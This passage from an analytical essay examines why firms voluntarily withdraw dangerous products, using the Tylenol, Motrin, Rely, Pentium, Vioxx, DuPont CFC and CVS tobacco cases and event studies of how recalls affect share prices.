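Johnson & Johnson's written statement of principles, the Credo, puts the people the company serves ahead of profit. Burke and other executives talked about it in interviews during the campaign to relaunch Tylenol, and many later accounts credit it with the recall. The timing of the interviews is a reason for caution, because by then the company was promoting its good character as well as its new bottles.

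Reports from the time describe other motives. Burke told Moore that he worried about the Johnson & Johnson name, which the company reserved for a few products such as baby goods and Band-Aids. Fewer than 1 percent of consumers knew that the company owned Tylenol before the poisonings, and more than 47 percent knew afterwards. In its November letter to the health secretary, the company gave three reasons for restoring the brand: its duty to consumers, its duty to employees and stockholders, and the need to show that terrorism doesn't work. It didn't mention the Credo, though putting consumers first does sound like it. The judge in the insurance case, who had no stake in the story, concluded that the company wanted to prevent deaths, to calm people's fears and, "less altruistically", to restore Tylenol's position.

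These motives are compatible. A chairman who believed in the Credo may well have found the decision easier, and Burke said he had trouble convincing McNeil's staff that "we didn't care what it cost to fix the problem." But the company had the same principles when it was much less cautious, which weakens the Credo as an explanation. Before the murders, it had received nearly 300 complaints about tampering, mix-ups or contamination. It sold Tylenol in tamper-evident packages to hospitals but not to shops. David Collins, who chaired McNeil, told the Tribune that the company had considered safety seals for years, although he also said that nobody could have foreseen such a crime. The seals it later introduced cost an estimated 2.4 cents a package.

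The company was also slow to warn people about a danger of the drug itself. An investigation published by Florida Bulldog (2013) found that Johnson & Johnson had spent more than three decades fighting warnings and dose limits for acetaminophen, Tylenol's active ingredient. McNeil opposed a modest government campaign to teach people about the risks, in part because it would hurt sales. An overdose doesn't make the national news the way a poisoner does, and a stronger warning might reduce sales permanently, whereas the 1982 recall was over in weeks.

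### The end of the capsules

The new packaging did not prevent another death. In February 1986 Diane Elsroth, a 23-year-old stenographer, died in Yonkers, New York, after taking a poisoned capsule from a newly opened bottle. Investigators then found a second poisoned bottle nearby with all three seals intact, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cyanide Found in 2nd Tylenol Bottle; Warning Issued*. FBI technicians found that someone could remove and replace the seals in less than an hour without leaving obvious signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Held Tainted After Leaving Plant*.

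This time Burke at first only asked shops to take the capsules off their shelves and customers to stop using them. When reporters asked why he hadn't recalled the capsules nationally, he said the company didn't think a recall would accomplish anything at that point, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Thousands of shops had again acted before the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Death Called Isolated* reported that stores in at least 34 states had pulled the drug by the Tuesday after Elsroth's death. Within days, Johnson & Johnson gave up over-the-counter capsules altogether.

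Capsules made up about a third of Tylenol's $525 million in annual sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, so the company was giving up a line worth roughly $175 million a year. It kept any of those sales that moved to its tablets and caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped pills. McNeil ran its factories around the clock to fill the empty shelf space before rivals could, and offered shops credit towards the new pills, according to Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time*. Before the company decided to drop capsules, one investment manager had expected it to lose at least $50 million in sales. The company's shares fell $5.50 that week, to $48.

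Burke later said he wished the company had never gone back to selling capsules. It could have stopped in 1982, when it already made tablets and was urging customers to switch to them. But a capsule sold for about 5.5 cents, a penny more than a tablet, and a Merrill Lynch analyst credited the more expensive format with much of the growth in the painkiller market. In 1984 the company also turned down a supplier's capsule with halves sealed together by sound waves. A company spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Rejected New Tamper-Resistant Capsule in 1984* that the company had seen nothing better than its triple seal.

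Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Tylenol capsules for about ten weeks in 1982, then brought them back with seals that failed to prevent further tampering. It stopped selling the capsules permanently after another death, when it had a substitute in production and knew that the seals could be bypassed.

### Motrin in 2009

Johnson & Johnson acted differently in 2009, when the public didn't know about a defect in some packets of Motrin, another of its painkillers. The company hired contractors to pose as shoppers and buy the packets from stores instead of announcing a recall. They collected about 88,000 tablets, according to Retro Report, and the public learned of the scheme only in 2010.

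The company paid to take a defective product off the shelves, but buying up stock quietly does nothing for people who already have the tablets at home, since they can't return a product they don't know is defective. Secrecy also makes it harder for regulators to check whether the company has found all the defective stock. It fits Ben-Shahar's argument that a firm may fear a public recall because it draws attention to the defect. In 1982 that fear hardly mattered, because a medical examiner had announced the poisonings on television before the company recalled anything.

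### What made the recall easier

Judged by the six questions from the first section, the circumstances of 1982 mostly favoured a recall. The harm was quick, deadly and easy to trace to a bottle. More unusually, 87 percent of Tylenol users in the company's own survey understood that the maker was not responsible for the deaths. The FDA had also said publicly that the tampering had not happened in the factories. Johnson & Johnson could therefore recall Tylenol without admitting any fault in the drug or in how McNeil made it. A company that has to recall a product because its own design is dangerous can't expect the same sympathy. The victims' families still sued Johnson & Johnson over the unsealed bottles, and it settled in 1991 for an undisclosed sum without admitting wrongdoing.

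The revenue at stake was large but did not threaten the company, which owned 149 businesses besides McNeil. Burke said that the decisions would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate company. Klein and Leffler's model would also predict more care from a firm with so many other trusted brands to protect. There was no national order, but a city ban and public warnings had already damaged the market. The company could also return to the market, first with tablets and then with sealed capsules.

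Competition is the only condition that clearly made the recall more expensive. Rival painkiller makers kept selling, and American Home Products ran two plants around the clock to produce more of its acetaminophen brand, Anacin-3. Johnson & Johnson accepted the risk of losing sales to them, although frightened customers were already switching. Burke, the chairman, had the final say, and he took over the response from McNeil and ran it from headquarters. He was still chairman in 1986, when he again waited several days before taking stronger action than shops and officials had.

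Companies do sometimes give up revenue for safety: Johnson & Johnson spent about $100 million on a recall that no federal agency had ordered. Nearly all the circumstances that might explain its decision were present at once, so this case alone can't show which mattered most. Comparing 1982 with 2009 helps a little, because the company was the same and the public knew about only the 1982 problem. But the company had different executives in 2009, and the country wasn't frightened by a string of murders, so the comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of having Burke as chairman.

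## Other withdrawn products: tampons, processors, painkillers, refrigerants and cigarettes

Several conditions favoured the Tylenol recall at once. Five other cases help to separate them, because the pressure on the firm came from a different source in each. A federal agency threatened Procter & Gamble over its Rely tampon, and Intel faced a backlash from customers over a faulty processor. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a bad result in its own clinical trial. DuPont gave up a family of refrigerants after governments signed a treaty to limit them. The drugstore chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes although no national law or new evidence obliged it to.

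### Rely: a regulator's threat

Toxic shock syndrome is a rare and sometimes fatal illness caused by bacterial toxins. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, published three notices about it in 1980, one of its investigators recalled in a CDC interview. On 23 May the agency reported 55 cases. On 27 June it published the first studies of the causes, which linked the illness to tampons. On 19 September it named Rely, a Procter & Gamble brand. The company therefore knew by the end of June that tampons were under suspicion, and by September that its own brand was under particular suspicion.

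*Risk Factors for Development of Toxic Shock Syndrome* describes how investigators singled out the brand by telephoning 50 women who had fallen ill in July or August and 150 women of the same ages who had not. All 50 patients used tampons, compared with 125 of the others, and among tampon users the patients were more likely to have chosen Rely. Time's *A Verdict on Tampons* reports that 71 percent of one group of patients had used Rely, although it had only about 20 percent of the market, a pattern that a doctor with a single patient could not have seen.

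The company withdrew Rely within days of the September finding and ran advertisements telling women to stop using the tampons and ask for refunds, according to Time's *Tampon Tussle*. Vostral (2017), in *Toxic shock syndrome, tampons and laboratory standard–setting*, writes that the FDA had pressured the company and threatened a recall. According to a case study, *Procter and Gamble and Toxic Shock Syndrome*, the threat worked because a forced recall would have required the company to admit that Rely was unsafe, and injured women could have used the admission in court. In Ben-Shahar's model, fear of such an admission delays recalls. Here it probably hastened the withdrawal, because the FDA was more likely to force a recall the longer the company waited.

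The case study puts the cost at $75 million after tax. Time reported that tampons made up less than 1 percent of Procter & Gamble's $10.8 billion in sales, so they brought in less than $108 million a year. If the company could deduct the whole loss at the 46 percent tax rate of the time, it lost about $139 million before tax. That is more than a year's tampon sales, but only about 1.3 percent of the company's total sales. The loss presumably included scrapped stock and equipment as well as refunds.

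Rely never came back. About 400 people sued, and the company reportedly paid at least $58 million in settlements, according to Gizmodo's *The Terror of Toxic Shock Syndrome, Where Did it Go?*. A jury awarded $300,000 to the family of Patricia Kehm, who died of toxic shock, in a case that later reached a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit (1983). Other makers kept selling tampons, and a New England supermarket chain told Time that their sales had not dropped. The CDC later noted that toxic shock became much rarer after Rely disappeared and women moved away from highly absorbent tampons, but it could not say exactly how Rely had raised the risk.

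Procter & Gamble's withdrawal only just counts as restraint. The company may have acted sooner than the FDA could have forced it to, but it was avoiding an order it expected.

### Pentium: angry customers and one very large one

Intel's Pentium processor had a fault in its floating-point unit, the part of the chip that does arithmetic with decimals, which made certain rare divisions come out slightly wrong. Nobody is known to have come to harm, so this isn't really a safety case. But fear of injury claims can't explain Intel's response, which makes it a fairly clean test of the reputation model.

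Intel knew about the flaw in its Pentium processor before its customers did and didn't tell them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). After the flaw became public in late 1994, Intel offered new chips only to certain sophisticated users, which made the others angrier. In December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. On 20 December Intel (1994) said it would exchange the chip for any owner concerned about the "subtle flaw". It apologized for its earlier policy but not really for the chip, which it still considered to have "an extremely minor problem", The Moscow Times reported.

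Intel took a pretax charge of $475 million, according to its 1994 annual report. The charge, about 4 percent of that year's revenue, covered replacements and discarded stock. *How we miscalculated*, a first-person account from inside Intel, compares it to half a year's research and development budget and describes how Intel kept its factories running through their usual Christmas shutdown to switch to corrected chips. The final cost may have been smaller, because Intel had deliberately estimated high to avoid a second charge.

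Intel never had to stop selling Pentiums. Shipments in the last quarter of 1994 were double those of the quarter before, and Intel's revenue grew 41 percent in 1995, to $16.2 billion. MicroDesign Resources (1995), which published a newsletter about processors, thought much of the criticism of Intel's error statistics was unjustified. It believed Intel gave in to protect a public image that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Klein and Leffler's model would predict this of a firm that has spent heavily on its name. But a firm that understood the value of its name should have replaced the chips at once, and Intel held out for weeks. IBM's decision may have mattered more than the complaints of individual owners, because a big computer maker could cut Intel's sales immediately. The two pressures came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

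In 1997 Intel publicly acknowledged another processor flaw while launching the Pentium II. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997), the company said software could fix the problem and that it didn't expect to replace any chips. Intel had perhaps learned to be candid, but admitting a flaw also cost it much less this time.

### Vioxx: prompt in 2004, slow since 2000

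Merck introduced Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that would be easier on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but about four times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, which would make Vioxx look dangerous by comparison even if it was harmless. VIGOR could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group.

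Vioxx stayed on sale, with information about the heart attacks added to its label in 2002. Merck then learned more from APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug could stop growths called polyps from coming back in the colon. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo, and naproxen could not explain the difference because the comparison group was not taking it. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, with immediate effect, according to its *2004 Annual Report*.

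About two million people were taking Vioxx at the time, and its sales had reached $2.5 billion in 2003, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. That was about 11 percent of Merck's revenue, the largest share in any of these five cases. CNN Money (2005) reported that the withdrawal reduced Merck's 2004 earnings by 25 cents a share, which is roughly $550 million. The company's earlier estimate of 50 to 55 cents, reported in CNN Money (2004), probably included lost sales as well. Merck lost up to $750 million in Vioxx sales in the last quarter of the year and set aside another $604 million for legal defence, according to PharmaTimes' *Vioxx withdrawal hits Merck financials*. It still made a profit of $5.8 billion in 2004. Three years later it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

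Merck arguably acted responsibly, since no agency had ordered it to stop selling the drug. Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, said the company could probably have kept selling it with the new data on its label. He decided against that because patients had other treatments and the data raised questions. Merck had also paid for the trial that led to the withdrawal, and it gave up a ninth of its revenue while Pfizer went on selling a similar painkiller, Celebrex.

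Critics count Merck's delay from 2000. For naproxen alone to explain the VIGOR result, it would have to have prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck could have tested its explanation with a placebo-controlled trial designed to study the heart. Instead, the answer came as a by-product of APPROVe, a trial of a new use for Vioxx. Four years of sales at the 2003 rate would have brought in about $10 billion, twice the later settlement. That shows how strong the temptation to wait was, though it doesn't prove that waiting was profitable, since revenue isn't profit.

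By September 2004, keeping Vioxx on the market had also become much less attractive. With a stronger heart warning, the drug would have sold less, and every new patient who had a heart attack could have cited the APPROVe trial in court. Merck therefore gave up much less than $2.5 billion a year when it withdrew Vioxx.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different decisions. Merck acted quickly once it had the placebo comparison, and went further than the law required. Its earlier conduct is harder to defend. VIGOR recorded only about twenty heart attacks, so Merck had some grounds to doubt the fourfold difference. But it took that doubt as a reason to keep selling the drug, when it could have moved quickly to resolve it.

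### DuPont: a promise kept after fourteen years

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, was the world's largest producer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont thought the evidence was too weak to justify regulation, but it promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health (Smith, 1998).

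Consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays before the harm from CFCs was proven, and Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its products. A federal ban on most aerosol uses followed in 1978, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because European governments didn't impose the same ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont then insisted that any further controls be international.

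In the early 1980s new studies lowered the predicted loss of ozone from over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes and led the industry's opposition to more regulation. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried, and the company came out in support of a worldwide limit. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

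On 22 February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to honour its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes his reply at greater length and shows that he also claimed nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any change in the ozone. On 15 March an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont said it would aim to phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company was giving up $600 million in annual sales, about 2 percent of its total, and that officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

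DuPont's managers said they based the decision on the science, and one testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. The company also went well beyond the 50 percent cut the treaty required, before the substitutes were ready. In 1991 it urged the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the official timetable and moved its own deadline for CFCs to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

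Maxwell and Briscoe give a commercial explanation. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. Smith puts the after-tax operating income at 3 percent of sales in the early 1980s. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers wouldn't pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so the substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. By Smith's account, DuPont raised its research spending on CFCs and their substitutes to the company's usual level only in 1988, once the treaty was in place. An executive warned his colleagues that rivals would announce a withdrawal first if DuPont hesitated, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit.

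On this account, DuPont had effectively made its choice in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only sped it up. This explains the company's support for the treaty well but makes Heckert's letter of 4 March hard to understand. If a complete phase-out already made commercial sense, he had little reason to refuse one and then reverse himself within three weeks. The panel's report must have changed something, and the timing fits two explanations. Managers may have concluded from the report that CFCs were more dangerous than they had thought, or that governments would now ban them whatever DuPont did. Bills that went further than the treaty were already before Congress.

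The strongest criticism of DuPont is that in the early 1980s it defended CFCs partly by arguing that no good substitutes existed, although it had stopped looking for them. With its laboratories, DuPont could influence whether substitutes would be found.

The phase-out was also slow. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995 and said the government and its customers had asked it to. Selling substitutes was less lucrative than DuPont had expected, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning and Congress restricted some of the substitutes. But the replacements for Freon eventually made more money than Freon had, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

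### CVS: cigarettes and a health business

On 5 February 2014, CVS Caremark, the second-largest American drugstore chain, said it would stop selling tobacco at its more than 7,600 stores by October. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so new evidence can't explain the timing. Medical and pharmacists' associations had publicly opposed tobacco sales in pharmacies, as Drug Store News pointed out, but no federal law prohibited them.

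CVS Caremark estimated in its *Form 8-K* (2014), a filing for investors, that it would lose about $2 billion a year in revenue "from the tobacco shopper", or 17 cents a share. That was about 1.6 percent of its total revenue. The wording suggests that the estimate includes other things smokers would no longer buy at CVS. In the same filing, the company left its 2014 earnings forecast and five-year projections unchanged.

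*CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* (Felberbaum, 2014) reports that CVS was trying to grow by working more closely with doctors, hospitals and other care providers. Selling cigarettes was an embarrassment in that business. PBS reported that the company's chief medical officer thought dropping them would give it a "competitive advantage" in deals with physicians. CVS also told investors that it had found ways to make up the lost profit, but did not make clear what they were.

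Of the five firms, CVS had the most freedom to keep selling its product, so its decision is the clearest case of restraint. But the decision may have done little to reduce smoking directly, because smokers could easily buy cigarettes elsewhere. Walgreens, its larger competitor, still sold tobacco, and pharmacies accounted for less than 5 percent of American cigarette sales in 2009, according to KFF Health News' *CVS To Stop Selling Cigarettes By Fall*.

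### What the five cases have in common

| | Rely | Pentium | Vioxx | DuPont's CFCs | CVS tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the harm visible and traceable?** | Through statistics on patients | Users could reproduce the error, but no known injuries | Through clinical trials | Through atmospheric science, with no identifiable victims | Traceable to smoking, hardly to the shop |
| **Share of revenue** | Under 1% | One-off charge of about 4% | About 11% | About 2% | About 1.6% |
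| **Order or threat** | FDA threatened a recall | None from government; IBM halted shipments | No order, but lawsuits likely | Treaty signed, stricter bills pending | No federal order |
| **Substitute or way back** | None | Corrected chip | None for Merck; patients had other drugs | Substitutes about five years away | Growing health business |
| **Rivals** | Kept selling tampons | Sold chips without the flaw | Pfizer kept selling Celebrex | Treaty limited them too | Walgreens kept selling |
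| **Who decided, and how long it lasted** | Company, under FDA pressure; permanent | Management, after weeks of refusal; flawed chip gone for good | Management under Gilmartin; permanent | Senior management; permanent after a slow phase-out | Management; permanent |

The clearest feature these firms share is that none risked its survival. Even Merck, with 11 percent of its revenue at stake, remained very profitable. Each firm also had a larger business that keeping the product on sale could have damaged, through lawsuits, lost trust or a conflict with the company's plans.

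The other conditions were present in only some of the cases. The threat of government action was important for Rely and CFCs but not for the Pentium or CVS. Procter & Gamble and Merck withdrew their products with no replacement ready. Procter & Gamble, Merck and CVS all acted while competitors kept selling, so competition doesn't rule out restraint, at least when the firm can afford the loss. DuPont had more to fear from rivals because it had already lost ground to the Europeans, and it wanted a treaty that bound everyone.

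The firms also waited very different lengths of time after the first public warning: Procter & Gamble about three months, Merck four years and DuPont fourteen. The more easily outsiders could tie the harm to the product, the sooner the firm acted. Toxic shock struck within days and could be linked to one brand, whereas heart attacks are common in people who have never taken Vioxx, and nobody can trace a case of skin cancer to a particular can of Freon. Intel fits this pattern less neatly, since anyone with a flawed chip could demonstrate the error and the company still resisted for weeks.

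In all five of these hand-picked cases, the firm eventually withdrew its product. Such cases can suggest which conditions make withdrawal more likely, but estimating how often firms in those conditions withdraw a product would require a sample that also includes firms that kept selling.

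## What studies of many recalls show about costs and motives

Researchers have studied hundreds of recalls to find out what a recall usually costs and which firms are usually quick to announce one. Economists measure how share prices move when a firm announces a recall, and management scholars look for traits that the quicker firms share. Marketing researchers run experiments on how consumers judge a company that recalls a product or refuses to.

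### How an event study works

An event study estimates the effect of news on a firm's value from the part of its share-price move that the market does not explain. Researchers use past trading to predict how the shares would have moved without the news. Suppose the shares of the heater company from the first section usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day the company announces a recall, the market rises 0.5 percent, so its shares should rise 0.6 percent, but they fall 2.4 percent. The difference between the actual and predicted moves, called the abnormal return, is minus 3 percent, which for a company worth $1.5 billion is a loss of $45 million. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react to it.

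A single recall is weak evidence of how recalls affect share prices, because share prices move for many reasons. If a company's shares normally have unexplained movements of 2 percent a day, a 3 percent fall after a recall could easily be chance. Across 100 recalls, the chance movements mostly cancel out and leave an error of only about 0.2 percent in the average, so an average fall of 3 percent would be hard to attribute to chance.

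The method works only if the announcement is a surprise and nothing else important happens to the firm in the same days. Recalls often aren't a surprise, since newspapers may have been reporting accidents for weeks.

### Drug makers and carmakers

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) compares the fall in firms' market value after drug and car recalls with the out-of-pocket cost of those recalls, such as repairing cars or destroying pills. The car sample included 63 recalls from 1975 to 1981. Shareholders lost far more than the recalls themselves cost, and rival firms lost value too.

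Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) soon challenged the result for cars in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, a re-examination with the same main title as the original study. After correcting problems they saw in the car data, they found little evidence that recalls significantly hurt shareholders. Stephan found similar results with more recent data in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, which examined 201 American car recalls from 1980 to 2016. There was no statistically significant abnormal return, either in the eleven days around the announcement or in the middle five.

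Shareholders could have lost money even with a result like Stephan's. Suppose again that unexplained movements are about 2 percent a day. Over eleven days they would add up to about 6.6 percent for a single recall, which leaves an error of nearly 0.5 percent in the average of 201 recalls. The study would then probably miss any average loss smaller than about 0.9 percent. For a carmaker worth $50 billion, that is $450 million, enough to repair 900,000 cars at $500 each. By NHTSA's figures, the average recall in 2025 covered about 31,000 units. Carmakers are so large that their market value could fall by several times the cost of a typical recall without the study detecting it.

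Losses are easier to find outside the car industry. Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, found negative abnormal returns for recalls and withdrawals of other goods. The returns were more negative when the firm replaced the product or refunded the price. Refunds cost more than repairs, but investors may also take them as a sign that the firm has no fix.

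*Product Recalls and Security Prices* has the largest of these samples, with 1,460 recalls that American agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. The recalling firms again lost value, but their rivals briefly gained it, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman found that rivals lost value too. Both results may be right for different kinds of defect. A contaminated batch at one factory sends customers to competitors, while a danger in a whole class of drug frightens customers away from every firm that sells it. The first kind makes restraint more expensive, because the firm falls behind its rivals as well as losing sales.

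### How much Johnson & Johnson lost

The Tylenol poisonings suit an event study unusually well because they came as a complete surprise. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's loss of market value far exceeded both the direct costs and the losses that other painkiller makers shared. Mitchell took this as support for Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation.

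Mitchell also looked at later poisonings of painkillers. Only the 1986 Tylenol case brought significant losses, and the other brands had much less reputation to lose. This fits the theory, but the difference could also come from how much each brand earned. Tylenol made a lot of money for its owner, and a scare about a minor brand might be too small to affect a large company's share price, whatever buyers thought of the brand.

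*The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) estimates that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29 percent of its market value, or $2.31 billion, which is more than 40 times the $50 million after-tax charge for the recall. The loss looks too large to be the value of the Tylenol name alone. Tylenol earned 17 percent of the company's net income, so if investors valued those earnings like the rest, losing the whole brand would have cost them 17 percent. Investors may have feared for baby powder and Band-Aids too, or panicked. The estimate may also include the effects of unrelated news. American share prices rose steeply in October 1982, so part of the abnormal loss could come from the company's shares failing to keep up with the market rather than falling.

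A second reason for doubt comes from *Brand Names* (1999), lecture notes that summarize Mitchell's work. Maloney, who wrote them and worked with Mitchell on a study of air crashes, says that the advertising that restored Tylenol over the following year cost about as much as shareholders had lost. The company is very unlikely to have spent anything like $2.31 billion on advertising, since it had expected Tylenol to bring in about $500 million in 1983. Either shareholders lost much less or the comparison is very loose. *Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002), a Virginia Tech thesis, revisits Mitchell's calculation with other measures, such as the cost of building the brand and changes in its income. The exact loss is uncertain, but it still seems to have been much larger than the after-tax charge, because even a quarter of $2.31 billion would be more than ten times that charge.

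The poisonings also affected other drug makers, but later. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* reports that 28 other firms lost an average of $310 million each, or $8.68 billion in all, around the hearings and decisions on compulsory tamper-resistant packaging. If the packaging rules caused those losses, the industry had a strong reason to try to prevent the rules. But Johnson & Johnson's new seals cost about 2.4 cents a package. At a 10 percent interest rate, a loss of $8.68 billion is equivalent to $868 million a year, enough to pay for seals on 36 billion packages a year, or more than 150 for every American. New machinery and slower production would have added to the cost, but it is hard to see how they could have brought the total to $8.68 billion.

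### Whether investors are pricing lost trust

Economists who find a loss larger than the direct cost of a recall usually attribute the difference to lost reputation, but it could also include expected lawsuits, future regulation or error. Maloney points out that the goodwill may belong to dealers and distributors, in which case the price customers will pay might not fall.

Air crashes offer a better test, because some are the airline's fault and some aren't. An airline's shares typically fall about 2 percent relative to the market after a crash. Maloney and Mitchell found a larger fall when the airline was arguably at fault, and little or none when it wasn't. Insurance rates followed the same pattern, but shareholders lost more than insurance costs rose, and Maloney and Mitchell attributed the difference to damage to the brand. Tylenol doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since Johnson & Johnson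 lost heavily over a crime that most customers didn't blame it for. Passengers may treat an unavoidable crash as bad luck, but people afraid of cyanide will avoid the capsules no matter who put it there.

The most direct evidence that customers pay extra for trust comes from Coca-Cola's 1985 recipe change, which involved no danger. The company's shares fell more than 5 percent when it announced the new recipe and recovered only about 2 percent when it brought the old one back. Maloney describes work by Benjamin and Mitchell, who found that the premium in the price of the syrup Coca-Cola sold for making its drinks shrank by roughly as much as the shares had fallen.

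In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic uses recalls to estimate the value of firms' reputations. In the model, buyers infer from a recall that the firm has been making too little effort. The price they will pay falls, then climbs steadily until the next defect. Jovanovic fits the model to recall records and share prices and estimates that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value. By that estimate, a company worth $10 billion has about $830 million of reputation to lose, which is large compared with the cost of most recalls but very small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

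Jovanovic proposes a tax on recalls, combined with a steady subsidy to firms. This works in a model where defects lead to recalls, but if a firm can hide a defect, the tax gives it another reason to do so.

The same problem affects what all these results show about restraint. The risk of a large fall in the share price after a recall gives firms a good reason to avoid making defective products, but also a good reason to keep quiet about any they have already made.

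Suppose a recall would cost the heater company $90 million in market value, and exposure after a cover-up would cost it $150 million. If the chance of exposure is 40 percent, the expected cost of silence is $60 million, so the company says nothing. At 70 percent, the expected cost rises to $105 million, so it recalls the heaters. An event study can estimate the $90 million loss, but the company's decision also depends on the chance of exposure.

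### Why investors may dislike a prompt recall

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied recalls announced through the Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007. They found that firms that responded proactively to complaints lost more value than firms that were more passive, whatever the type of firm or product. This is the opposite of what one would expect if investors valued candour.

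The proposed explanation is that investors treat a prompt recall as a signal of bad news. They can't see how bad the defect is, so they judge it by how the firm behaves, and they assume that a company hurries to pull a product only when the danger is serious and the likely losses are large.

At least two other explanations fit the result. Firms may really move faster when the defect is worse, in which case investors are right about the defect and promptness costs the firm nothing. The other explanation is that a slow firm's shares may have already fallen before it announces the recall. Suppose two firms have identical defects, each of which will eventually lower the firm's value by 5 percent. One recalls the product before the public has heard of any problem, and its shares fall 5 percent that day. The other waits while complaints reach the newspapers. Its shares fall 4 percent over two months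 and another 1 percent when it announces the recall. A study of announcement days would wrongly conclude that waiting saved the second firm four-fifths of the loss.

Later share prices can help separate these explanations. If investors overestimate the danger when a firm acts promptly, its shares should recover once the defect turns out to be ordinary. There is some evidence of this for cars, where firms that started recalls themselves lost more at first but were worth more in the long run. If the defect really was worse, the shares should not recover. Under the timing explanation, they should not recover either, but prompt and slow firms should lose about the same amount when losses are counted from the first complaint.

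Eilert and colleagues (2017), in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, found that investors punished carmakers for delaying recalls, which at first seems to contradict Chen, Ganesan and Liu. But they looked at defects that were already under investigation. Investors who know about an investigation learn less from the recall itself, so a quick one may mainly reassure them. If nobody has complained publicly about a toaster, investors often first learn of the problem from the recall. This would reconcile the two studies, and it suggests that investors penalize a prompt recall most when the firm acts before outsiders know about the defect.

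Eilert and colleagues also found that carmakers took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe. Severe problems may be harder to diagnose, but they also tend to be expensive, and customers would presumably want them recalled sooner. At least for cars, the finding is evidence against the idea that some firms recalled promptly simply because they had the worst defects.

### Which firms move first, and whether they learn

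*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak et al., 2021) analysed 4,271 medical device recalls from 2002 to 2013. Firms with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days (about 35 percent) sooner than firms with all-male boards. They also announced 120 percent more recalls for minor defects, where managers have the most freedom not to issue a recall.

These are big differences for a trait with no obvious connection to the cost of a recall. They suggest that the people in charge matter, which the models of a profit-maximizing firm leave out. But companies don't choose directors at random. A company that takes safety seriously may also appoint more women, and a firm with more minor recalls may simply have more minor defects.

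The cost of a recall also depends on what competitors are doing. *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), by Mukherjee and colleagues, covers 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013. About 73 percent came in clusters, in which one company's announcement set off a run of others. The company that went first suffered a share-price penalty as much as 67 percent larger than the penalties for those that followed. If managers know this, they have a motive to delay announcing a defect until a rival announces one, which can leave drivers at risk. By contrast, the DuPont executive who wanted to announce first in 1988 expected credit for it, probably because the industry was already moving away from CFCs.

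A recall also benefits a firm that learns from it. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) found that among carmakers selling in the United States from 1966 to 1999, voluntary recalls reduced later involuntary recalls more than involuntary ones did. They argue that managers who choose to act look for the underlying cause, while managers under orders become defensive and fix only what they must. Part of the effect could be mechanical, since a defect that a company has already recalled voluntarily can't later lead to a forced recall.

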